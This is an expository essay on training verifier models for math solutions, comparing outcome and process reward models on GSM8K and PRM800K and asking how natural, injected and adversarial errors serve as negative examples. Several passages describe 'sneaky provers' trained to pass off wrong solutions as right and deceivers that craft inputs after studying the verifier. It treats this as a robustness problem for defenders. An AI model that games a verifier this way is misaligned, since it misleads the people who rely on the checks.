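# Naturally occurring model errors as negative examples for training verifiers

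## Verifiers and the wrong solutions they learn from

A verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many attempts at a problem and to reward another model during training. A verifier learns from both right and wrong solutions, and the easiest wrong ones to collect are a language model's failed attempts to solve problems. It is much less clear whether a verifier trained on these failures stays accurate when it faces stronger models, heavy search, and solutions written to deceive it.

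### One problem and three attempts

Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? A correct solution divides the money into five parts of 20 dollars and gives one part to Brad, which leaves 80 dollars for Jeff. A wrong solution gives Brad 100 dollars and multiplies that by four to get 400 dollars for Jeff.

Both solutions appear in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). A person wrote the correct one, and a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family wrote the wrong one. The wrong solution is a natural error, meaning that the model made the mistake while trying to solve the problem, without being asked to make one. A 175-billion-parameter model from the same family failed in a different way. It correctly reduced the problem to 5x = 100, then wrote x = 25 and gave Jeff 100 dollars.

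The generator is the model that writes candidate solutions. To train a verifier on its output, someone has to label each solution, commonly in one of two ways. An outcome label covers the whole solution and usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known one, so 400 and 100 both count as wrong, while a solution that reaches 80 by bad reasoning counts as right. A step label covers a single line. In the 175-billion-parameter attempt, every line up to 5x = 100 is correct and the line x = 25 is the first mistake.

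A verifier trained on outcome labels is called an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained on step labels is called a process reward model (PRM). Even when both score every line, the ORM estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while the PRM estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*). If the steps up to 5x = 100 are correct, an ideal PRM gives a score of 1, but an ideal ORM gives a lower score if the generator often gets division wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the PRM's step scores to get one score for the solution. Three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.10 give about 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to make the solution's score low.

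The simplest use of either kind is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions from the generator and keeping the one with the highest verifier score. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100, and their smaller verifier scored the 400-dollar solution highest, which makes it a false acceptance as well as a natural error.

### Why not just use the answer key?

When the correct answer to a problem is known, a short program can check a model's answer against it and label the answer right or wrong. Developers now rely on such programs for much of the training on mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers these programs accept are correct, but that they wrongly reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average.

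But an answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, so a person choosing among a hundred attempts at a new problem doesn't have one. Explanations and most open-ended work have no final answer to compare with a key, and proofs often don't either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for this reason. They observe that models rewarded only for final answers still write invalid proofs, and often judge proofs with obvious flaws to be valid. To train the verifier, they had a model write proofs of competition problems, and mathematical experts scored the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

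Some evidence suggests that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on difficult open-ended mathematics, had three models grade their own solutions. Their grades matched those of human annotators on a consistently larger share of steps than the models had got right. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would match the annotators on exactly the steps it got right. To do better, a model only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

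### Where wrong solutions come from

Suppose a verifier saw only correct solutions in training. It could reach a perfect training score by giving 1 to everything. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a price on the missing negatives. In their model, the learner chooses from a finite set of |H| candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. If it sees both right and wrong solutions, with the first faulty step marked in each wrong one, then

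(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples are enough to bring the error rate down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 340 examples.

In the worst case, a learner that sees only correct solutions needs more than 250,000 of them to reliably produce a verifier that accepts no wrong solutions and at least half of the right ones. In the proof, all possible solutions are sorted into a million bins, one of which holds all the wrong ones, and each candidate verifier rejects exactly one bin. A correct solution eliminates only the candidate that rejects its bin, while a single wrong solution would identify the right candidate. Real verifiers may not be this hard to learn, and Balcan and colleagues describe more structured families for which correct examples are much more informative.

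One way to get negative examples is to sample solutions from a generator, label them, and keep the incorrect ones, which contain natural errors. Another is to inject errors, where a person, a rule or a prompted model deliberately puts a mistake into a correct solution, for instance by changing 100/5 = 20 to 100/5 = 25. In the training data of *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a fifth of the solutions contain one to four synthetic mistakes at randomly chosen steps. That data was meant to teach models to correct themselves, not to train verifiers. The location of an injected error is known without extra labeling, but the designer has to decide in advance what mistakes look like.

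Adversarial errors come from a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this model a sneaky prover in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. This training targets the verifier's weaknesses directly, but it requires extra rounds of reinforcement learning and problems with known answers. In their experiments, the method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or had a ten-thousandth of its computing power. If ordinary mistakes were enough, a developer could skip these steps and would not have to build a model to pass off wrong work as right.

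### The gap between training and use

Let P be the distribution of wrong solutions that the training generator produces, and Q the distribution of wrong solutions that the verifier meets in use. Let V(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for solution z to problem x. On wrong solutions, the usual training procedure minimises

the average, over z drawn from P, of −log(1 − V(x, z)).

The user cares about the false acceptance rate under Q, the share of wrong solutions drawn from Q that score above the passing threshold. Training controls this rate only as far as P and Q overlap, or as far as the verifier happens to generalise. Suppose one kind of mistake makes up 0.1% of P and 30% of Q. Passing every instance of it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the verifier's false acceptance rate under P, but makes the rate under Q at least 30%. In general, the rate under Q can be as much as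 r times the rate under P, where r is the largest value of Q(z)/P(z) over all wrong solutions z. If Q contains mistakes that the training generator never makes, r has no upper limit.

Balcan and colleagues warn that the guarantee from the 340 examples covers only solutions from the same source as the training data, and that using the verifier can itself change that source. If the verifier flags a generator's fifth step as faulty, the generator will naturally replace that step and keep trying until a solution passes. That solution no longer comes from the distribution the guarantee covers.

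Q can drift from P in at least three ways, and the most obvious is a stronger generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge mathematical solutions from many others. On problems where every generator had made at least one mistake, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The judge was a general model following a prompt, with no special training on any model's errors, so the drop occurred because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect, not because the judge failed to transfer from one training set to another.

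Search shifts the distribution even when the generator stays the same. If a kind of wrong solution has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a single sample, its chance of appearing at least once in a best-of-1,000 search is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the verifier also scores it above any correct solution, the verifier selects it whenever it appears. Cobbe and colleagues saw performance decline in this way when they searched through more than 400 solutions per problem.

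Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) quantified the gap in software repair. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, they trained a coding model to write tests that distinguish correct bug fixes from incorrect ones, so the tests act as the verifier. The training negatives were injected bugs and the model's own failed repairs. The researchers then measured how often the tests rejected wrong repairs from sources increasingly different from the training data.

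| Source of the wrong repairs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of injected bug | 72% | 91% |
| Types of injected bug held out of training | 64% | 84% |
| Bugs written by a model not used in training | 58% | 79% |
| Natural errors from independent generators | 51% | 74% |

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the fall from 91% to 74% to moving away from the training distribution. That is doubtful, because the untrained model had no such training and fell further, from 72% to 51%. Most of the decline probably occurs because natural wrong repairs are harder to catch than injected bugs, whatever the verifier was trained on. Either way, a developer who tested only on familiar injected bugs would expect to miss 9% of wrong repairs but would miss 26%.

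A deceiver is the worst case, because it can choose Q after studying V. Soundness would protect against it, because a sound verifier rejects wrong solutions, including those meant to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues require the verifier to output 0 for every wrong solution, on every problem, from any prover in the same model family. Balcan and colleagues require it to reject every faulty solution, whoever wrote it, but only on most problems. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses a version for single steps, in which a verifier makes a "soundness mistake" if it places the first faulty step later than it really is.

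A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so definitions also require completeness, meaning that correct solutions pass. No one expects a neural network to achieve either perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a low false acceptance rate against attackers with a limited budget, and concede that they have no simple way to test against every possible sneaky prover. An average error rate is a poor substitute for such a test. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that when a generator trains against a verifier, the most important factor is whether the generator can learn to trigger the verifier's errors, rather than how common those errors are at the start.

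### Convincing and varied

Natural errors are, by definition, draws from P. Whether they are good enough depends on two properties of P.

The wrong solutions need to be convincing, meaning that the current verifier scores some of them highly. This is because the gradient of the loss function above with respect to the verifier's raw score (the number before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) equals V. A wrong solution that already scores 0.01 therefore produces a gradient one ninetieth as large as one that scores 0.90. Even a million wrong solutions that the verifier already rejects will teach it very little. Lightman and colleagues acted on the same idea when they sent human labellers wrong solutions that their best PRM had rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

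The errors in P also need to be varied. However convincing they are, they don't directly train the verifier on kinds of mistake that P leaves out, so it can catch those only by generalising. The more of Q these missing kinds make up, the less reliably a low training loss predicts how well the verifier will perform on Q.

A generator's errors can be varied or convincing without being both. A weak model may fail in many different ways that are all obvious, while a strong one may misread "four times as much" in the same plausible way in every sample.

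## Final-answer labels and the GSM8K verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on whatever mistakes their generator made, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They did little to make the errors varied and nothing to make them convincing, so their experiments are a good test of how well unselected natural errors work for training verifiers.

### The pipeline

The problems come from GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released with the paper. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and human contractors wrote both the problems and the solutions. The researchers trained on 7,500 problems and kept 1,000 for testing. They proceeded as follows:

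1. Finetune a GPT-3 model on the human solutions for two epochs (two passes through the training set). This model is the generator. With longer finetuning, its samples become too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7, a setting random enough that the samples differ.
3. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions for one epoch.
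5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

Labelling solutions by their final answers doesn't require anyone to read them, so 7,500 human solutions yield 750,000 labelled model solutions for little more than the cost of computing. But the labels are crude. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is labelled correct, and the label on a wrong solution doesn't show where it went wrong.

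A calculator also affects which errors remain. GPT-3 models often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them to mark their calculations, and a program filled in the results at test time. This prevents many arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the problem or enters the wrong calculation. On the Jeff and Brad problem, the 175-billion-parameter model entered 25 instead of 100/5, and the calculator returned 25.

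### One label for every token

The verifier normally starts as a copy of the generator. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token and used its raw score, scaled and shifted by two new parameters, as the verifier's score. The verifier therefore produces a score after every token of the solution.

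Let y be the solution's label and V_t the score after token t. The verifier's loss is

the average, over all tokens t in the solution, of (V_t − y)².

The researchers added the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the next token of the human solutions, and gave the two losses equal weight. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the kind of loss described in the previous section, made a negligible difference.

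Every token in a solution has the same target, y. Here is a wrong solution to the Jeff and Brad problem, with made-up scores. For simplicity, only the score at the end of each step counts.

| Step | Is it right? | Target | Score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x, so 5x = 100 | Yes | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| x = 25 | No | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Jeff gets 4 × 25 = 100 | Follows from the mistake | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

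The first step is the only correct one, but it accounts for 83% of the loss, so this example on its own pushes the verifier most strongly to reject that step.

The score for a step also depends on the other samples that contain it. Suppose 40 of the 100 samples begin with 5x = 100, and 28 of those reach the correct answer of 80 dollars. The first step then has a target of 1 in those 28 solutions and a target of 0 in the other 12. If the verifier gives the step a score of V, the total squared error is 28(V − 1)² + 12V², which is smallest at V = 28/40 = 0.7. If every sample that continues with x = 25 ends in a wrong answer, the best score after that step is 0. The drop from 0.7 to 0 shows where the mistake is, even though the labels only record whether each final answer is correct.

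*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proved that final-answer labels can teach a model which partial solutions are promising. When a model is trained on these labels with squared error, the best possible score for any partial solution is the share of samples beginning with it that end in the right answer. The paper used such scores to guide a 7-billion-parameter model as it wrote, which raised its success rate on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, from 11% to 78.7%.

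### Can the verifier find the mistake?

A verifier that can identify promising partial solutions doesn't necessarily identify which steps are wrong. A label of 0 rules out only the case where every step is right, which leaves seven possible patterns of right and wrong steps for a three-step solution and 255 for an eight-step one. The verifier has to narrow these down by comparing solutions, but real samples seldom share the same wording. It must treat "5x = 100" and "divide the money into five parts" as the same step before a correct final answer reached with one can count as evidence for the other.

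The comparison can also be misleading, because the score depends on the generator's skill as well as the steps so far. If the generator always made a mistake in the division after the correct line 5x = 100, that line would score 0, just as a false one would.

Longer solutions may make the problem much worse. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models reasoning as a chain in which each step blurs the effect of earlier ones, and proves that the information the final outcome gives about a step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. In one of Emadi's examples, a factory line, each stage preserves 85% of the signal. At that rate, about 32% of the signal from the first step would survive to the end of an eight-step solution, but only 0.03% to the end of a fifty-step one. The 85% figure doesn't come from a language model, so this calculation is only an illustration, but GSM8K's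 short solutions may make it an unusually favorable setting for final-answer labels.

A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It shows that reinforcement learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The theorem assumes the data cover the relevant partial solutions well. Emadi replies that the coverage it needs grows exponentially with chain length, so the two results apply to different situations.

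The GSM8K verifiers sometimes found the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues published the token-by-token scores of a 175-billion-parameter verifier on five hand-picked solutions. In one, the score falls gradually after a sound start, then becomes very low after the solution gives 64 dollars as the amount spent, when the total was 64 + 16 + 8 = 88. In another, the solution subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel, and the verifier accepts it.

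Five chosen examples can't show how often this happens. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides a proper test using ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. After training on 197,000 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored only 41.5 and 45.3 out of 100 with two existing methods that derive step scores from final-answer labels, without any written reasoning. The same model scored 63.8 with no verifier training, just by writing out a check of each step.

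Fan and colleagues then trained the model to write a check, label each step, and give a verdict on the whole solution. They rewarded it only when the verdict was right. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and the score of a version built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The same training added 0.7 points when the model gave its labels without writing a check first. So final-answer labels can be enough to improve error-finding, at least when the verifier reasons in writing and can already check steps to some extent.

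Without that ability, a model may learn something else from the labels. When Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its score for finding the wrong step peaked early and then declined. They suspect it learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong.

A model can also get much better at finding mistakes without getting much better at best-of-N selection. Training raised the longer-reasoning model's ProcessBench score by about 25 points, but when the model picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1%.

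### Results and ablations

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues compare this gain to that from making the model about 30 times larger. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a set of GSM8K problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate, by rough extrapolation, that finetuning alone would have needed a model with 10^16 parameters to reach 80%.

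These scores have since been surpassed. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 95.7% on GSM8K without a verifier, with less than a millionth of the parameters in that extrapolation. GSM8K is saturated, but the 2021 work still matters for its method and for what its ablations (experiments that change one part of the method at a time) suggest about learning from natural errors.

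The verifiers brought no benefit when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues think the verifiers memorised the answers. All 100 solutions to a training problem share one correct answer, so a verifier that has memorised "80" for the Jeff and Brad problem can label them all without using the reasoning. With only a few hundred problems, memorising the answers is easier than learning to recognise good reasoning. Sampling more solutions per problem wouldn't remove this shortcut, because the correct answer would still be the same for all of them.

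The researchers also compared scoring every token with giving a single score at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but eventually performed better, while the solution-level one soon began to overfit. They suggest that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which makes memorising harder. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one, which gained only slightly from dropout. Since dropout adds no information about which step is wrong, the advantage of token-level scoring probably came mostly from resistance to memorising, and less from an ability to locate errors.

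Verifiers also did better when trained with the language-modelling loss, and slightly better when they started from the generator's weights instead of the original GPT-3 model. Cobbe and colleagues give much the same reason for both, that a verifier benefits from having learned to model the kind of text it has to judge. This helps when the solutions come from the same generator but could hurt with a different one, which they didn't test.

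### Large generators and small verifiers

One ablation varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that verifiers may often use "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

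If they are right, natural errors have a serious weakness as training data. Suppose most of a generator's wrong solutions leave out one of the numbers in the problem. A verifier can then remove most of its loss by checking whether every number appears, and it can learn more only from the errors without this flaw. That check may not work on a stronger generator, which might use every number and still be wrong. Verifiers don't automatically learn even simple plausibility checks, since the smaller verifier favoured the 400-dollar solution.

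But the size ablation is weak evidence for this reading, because it measures the combined accuracy of a generator and a verifier, and a better generator raises that accuracy with any verifier. Suppose 40% of a large generator's solutions are right, and 10% of a small one's. A weak verifier passes 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, while a strong verifier passes 90% and 10%. Among the solutions that pass, 64% are right for the large generator with the weak verifier and 50% for the small generator with the strong verifier, even though the weak verifier is three times as likely to accept a wrong solution. This result doesn't depend on how either verifier works. Grade-school arithmetic may also be easier to check than to produce, in which case a small verifier could be checking it properly.

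Later results depend heavily on the setting. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard, but had a clear advantage otherwise. On fairly easy problems, GPT-4o's checking also cut the gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter generator from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, so a good verifier can sometimes make up for a weaker generator.

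Keeping the generator fixed and changing only the verifier is more informative. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) did this on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier consistently beat a 7-billion-parameter one. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) found that a large verifier greatly improved a small generator's results, but that using a small verifier to select among a large generator's answers gave worse results than a simple majority vote.

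This finding and the 2021 result can both be true, though they seem opposed, because *Math-Shepherd* measured the improvement over majority voting, whereas Cobbe and colleagues compared the accuracy of generator-verifier pairs. Both of the later experiments trained verifiers on labels from sampled continuations of partial solutions, not just on one final answer per solution. Still, a larger verifier should have had little advantage if verifiers could learn only crude cues.

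The best evidence that verifiers rely on coarse heuristics comes from a test in which Xu and colleagues removed the problem from the verifier's input and left only the solution. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter generator scored 54.0% without a verifier and 74.7% when an outcome reward model picked the best of eight solutions. With the problem removed, it still scored 68.6%, so about 70% of the verifier's benefit remained.

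That may be more than a crude shortcut. A careful reader who saw only the solution could still object to 5x = 100 followed by x = 25, but would have no reason to object to the 400-dollar solution, which starts from "Brad gets 100 dollars" and multiplies correctly by four. The verifier did use the problem when it had one, since pairing solutions with the wrong problems lowered accuracy to 53.8% and eliminated the benefit. Still, it seems to have relied mostly on whether a solution was consistent with itself. Training on natural errors from a weak generator reinforces this reliance because so many of them contradict themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that such surface-level errors become rarer as generators improve.

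### When the generator rarely fails

Final-answer labels also become a less reliable source of wrong solutions as generators get stronger. Cobbe and colleagues repaired or discarded the GSM8K problems on which contractors disagreed, but a later check of a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. If the answer key is wrong for one of these problems, a correct solution is labeled 0.

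Suspect answer keys hardly matter for a generator like the finetuned 6-billion-parameter model, which got 20.6% of problems right. Even if all of those keys were wrong, only about 2% of its supposed errors would be mislabelled. A generator that scores 95.7% has so few answers marked wrong that the same keys could account for up to 40% of them. Training on these mislabelled solutions would teach the verifier to reject correct work, so a developer with a strong generator needs harder problems, a cleaner answer key, or someone to read the solutions.

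## Human step labels and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and paid people to judge the solutions one step at a time. OpenAI released these judgements as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. Nearly all the mistakes in its solutions are natural errors.

### Reading until the first mistake

The problems come from the MATH dataset, and a single generator wrote the solutions. The researchers built the generator from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. They finetuned it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, then on some of its own correct solutions so that it would write one step per line.

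One of the problems asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The answer is 40,000, but the generator wrote a 16-step solution that ends in 320,000. Its first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers into primes. The third gives 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, but the correct factorization is 2⁶ × 5⁵. A labeller spent 4.6 minutes on the solution, marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative, then stopped. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 solutions that people labelled for the project would have taken nearly 8,000 hours.

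In PRM800K, a step is positive if it is correct, reasonable, easy to check and brings the solution closer. A step that meets the first three conditions but makes no progress is neutral. All other steps are negative, so a negative step can still be true. The instructions allowed about 30 seconds to check a step and told labellers to reject any step they would need pencil and paper to verify. A verifier trained on these labels therefore partly learns to reject reasoning that people can't easily follow. That might help against a generator that hides mistakes in dense algebra, but it also penalizes correct solutions that skip easy steps.

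Which step counts as the mistake can be a matter of convention. The labelling instructions include a solution to x² + x = 0 that factors the equation into x(x + 1) = 0, states that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true. The solution fails because it never considers x = 0, and the labeller is supposed to mark the final answer as the bad step.

Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution; seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. But a year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had given annotators the GSM8K reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake.

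To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 more such problems into each later round and removed labellers whose work became too poor. The 75% threshold was a minimum for each labeller rather than an estimate of the dataset's accuracy, but a labeller could meet it and still get a fair number of labels wrong.

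In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated several possible next steps at every point and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and solutions often continued through long runs of reasonable steps without making progress. The researchers then switched to complete solutions from the generator and collected the remaining labels in ten rounds. In each round, they mostly chose to label wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly.

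### Why stop there?

In the solution about 20!, steps 4 to 13 correctly work out the prime factors of 20!, and step 14 gives the correct rule, which is to take the lowest power of each prime that the two numbers share. The last two steps of the solution apply this rule to the false factorisation of 200,000. They follow logically from the earlier steps, but their conclusions are false, so it isn't obvious how to label them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for labelling only up to the first mistake.

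Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It makes step labels easier to compare with outcome labels, because both indicate whether a solution contains a mistake and step labels add only the location of the first one. It also limits the labelers' work, since without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right.

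The drawback is that the PRM isn't trained on the steps that follow a mistake. If it misses the false factorisation, it may not flag any later step, because those steps contain no new error.

Labels that stop at the first mistake also can't record a later repair, which recent reasoning models can make. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the cases. PRMs were particularly poor at predicting that these answers were right, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM did worse than one with 1.5 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more faithfully that nothing after a mistake can be correct. However, some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, and rejecting a solution is an error only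 if the generator repaired its mistake.

### Mostly wrong solutions, mostly correct steps

People produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality-control questions and the labels from tasks they couldn't complete left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach a correct answer, but 73.1% of the steps are correct.

Both figures can be true because a wrong solution usually begins with correct steps. If the first mistake is in the tenth step, the solution contributes nine correct steps and one wrong one.

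In fact, this would lead one to expect an even higher share of correct steps. The dataset has about 10.7 labels per solution, so one mistake in each wrong solution would make only 8% of the labels negative. Much of the difference probably comes from alternative steps. When a solution went wrong, labellers also rated other ways of continuing from the same point. In the example, the labeller rated four alternatives to the third step. Three were acceptable, and one made the same mistake using a factor tree. (Neutral steps may account for some of the difference too, if the 73.1% leaves them out.)

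This mixture of good and bad steps is useful for training because it makes shortcuts less effective. An ORM trained on the same 75,000 solutions could be right 85.8% of the time by rejecting everything, and it could do better still by learning which problems are hard, without examining any reasoning. A PRM that rejected every step would be wrong on about 73% of them, and learning which problems are hard wouldn't help it much in telling good steps from bad ones within the same attempt. Memorising the final answer, the shortcut that seems to have limited the GSM8K verifiers, doesn't reveal which step is the first bad one either.

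The correct steps are also a good comparison for the wrong ones because they come from the same generator, share a style, and often belong to the same solution. Style and topic are therefore poor clues to correctness. The rated alternatives to a wrong step are an even closer comparison because they follow the same earlier steps.

### Turning step scores into a solution score

The kind of ORM described in the previous section learns from a target at every token. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only at the end of each step, where it predicts the step's label as a single token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common way to do this: the model predicts negative, neutral or positive at each step boundary, and the loss ignores all other tokens.

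Best-of-N needs one number per solution. If p₁, p₂, …, p_T are the probabilities that the PRM gives to the T steps being correct, the score is

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

The product of the step scores is meant to be the probability that every step is correct. Labelling stops at the first incorrect step, so the PRM is trained on a fourth step only when the first three are acceptable. Its score for the fourth step therefore estimates the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled each step by whether everything so far was correct. With those labels, the score at the last step already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same possible errors more than once.

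A developer must also decide how to count neutral steps. If only positive steps counted as correct, the neutral steps at the start of the 20! solution would pull its score towards 0 before any mistake had occurred.

The main alternatives to the product are the minimum, which is the worst step's score, and the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product. These methods can rank the same solutions differently.

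| Solution | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, all at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 steps, four at 0.98 and one at 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 steps, all at 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The product of the step scores can rank a short solution with one doubtful step above a long one with none. Some penalty for length is reasonable, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. The penalty becomes a bias when the verifier scores even sound steps slightly below 1, because those small reductions compound. Using the minimum step score avoids this problem but doesn't account for the number of doubtful steps, so a solution with five steps at 0.78 ranks above one with a single weak step at 0.75.

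Length adds noise as well as bias. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, so errors in those scores accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, the typical error for a 20-step solution is twice that for a 5-step one. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that a PRM's expected squared error on this logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, assuming the step errors don't become negligible or largely cancel out. Their bound for an ORM doesn't depend on length.

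Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured the effect of the product's bias by replacing one solution in each pool of 32 with a copy of another that had a step deleted, then checking whether the verifier's choice changed. Averaged over seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean, and 10.1 points more often than with the minimum. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so a solution can score higher by explaining less. But with a PRM from the Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean differed by only one or two points. On the original pools, choosing with that PRM gave the right answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems under either rule, and to 372 or 369 of 500 MATH problems, depending on the rule. The rule seems to affect which solution is chosen more than whether its answer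 is right.

According to *CoLD* (2025), PRMs give longer steps higher scores regardless of their quality. When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, this bias would favour solutions that put their reasoning into a few long steps.

### The best of 1,860 solutions

PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the original MATH test set, so the researchers tested on the 500 that remained. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each problem and compared three ways of choosing among them. The simplest was a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer.

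| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Their absolute scores are no longer impressive. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.1% on MATH for a majority vote over eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter model.

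The PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM doesn't measure the value of step labels alone, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which gave it over ten times as many solutions as the PRM, with none in common. A program labelled the ORM's solutions by their final answers, so some flawed ones counted as correct. People labelled the PRM's solutions, and the researchers had picked many of those for being convincing. The larger training set should have helped the ORM, while the selection and the human labels should have helped the PRM.

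Training the ORM on PRM800K wouldn't have allowed a fair comparison with step labels, because so few of the dataset's solutions are correct. The researchers tried adding random samples to make up for this, but the ORM didn't improve. They then ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and step labels still worked better than outcome labels.

Lee and colleagues trained both an ORM and a PRM on PRM800K, starting from the same base models. When the verifiers chose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, the PRM beat the ORM, and the smaller ORM did worse than a majority vote. That supports the 2023 result, but the ORM may have been hurt by training on the lopsided mix that Lightman and colleagues had avoided. Across 14 subjects including law and health, the ORM and the PRM did about equally well. Another model had labelled the steps for that test, so noisy labels may have removed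 the PRM's advantage.

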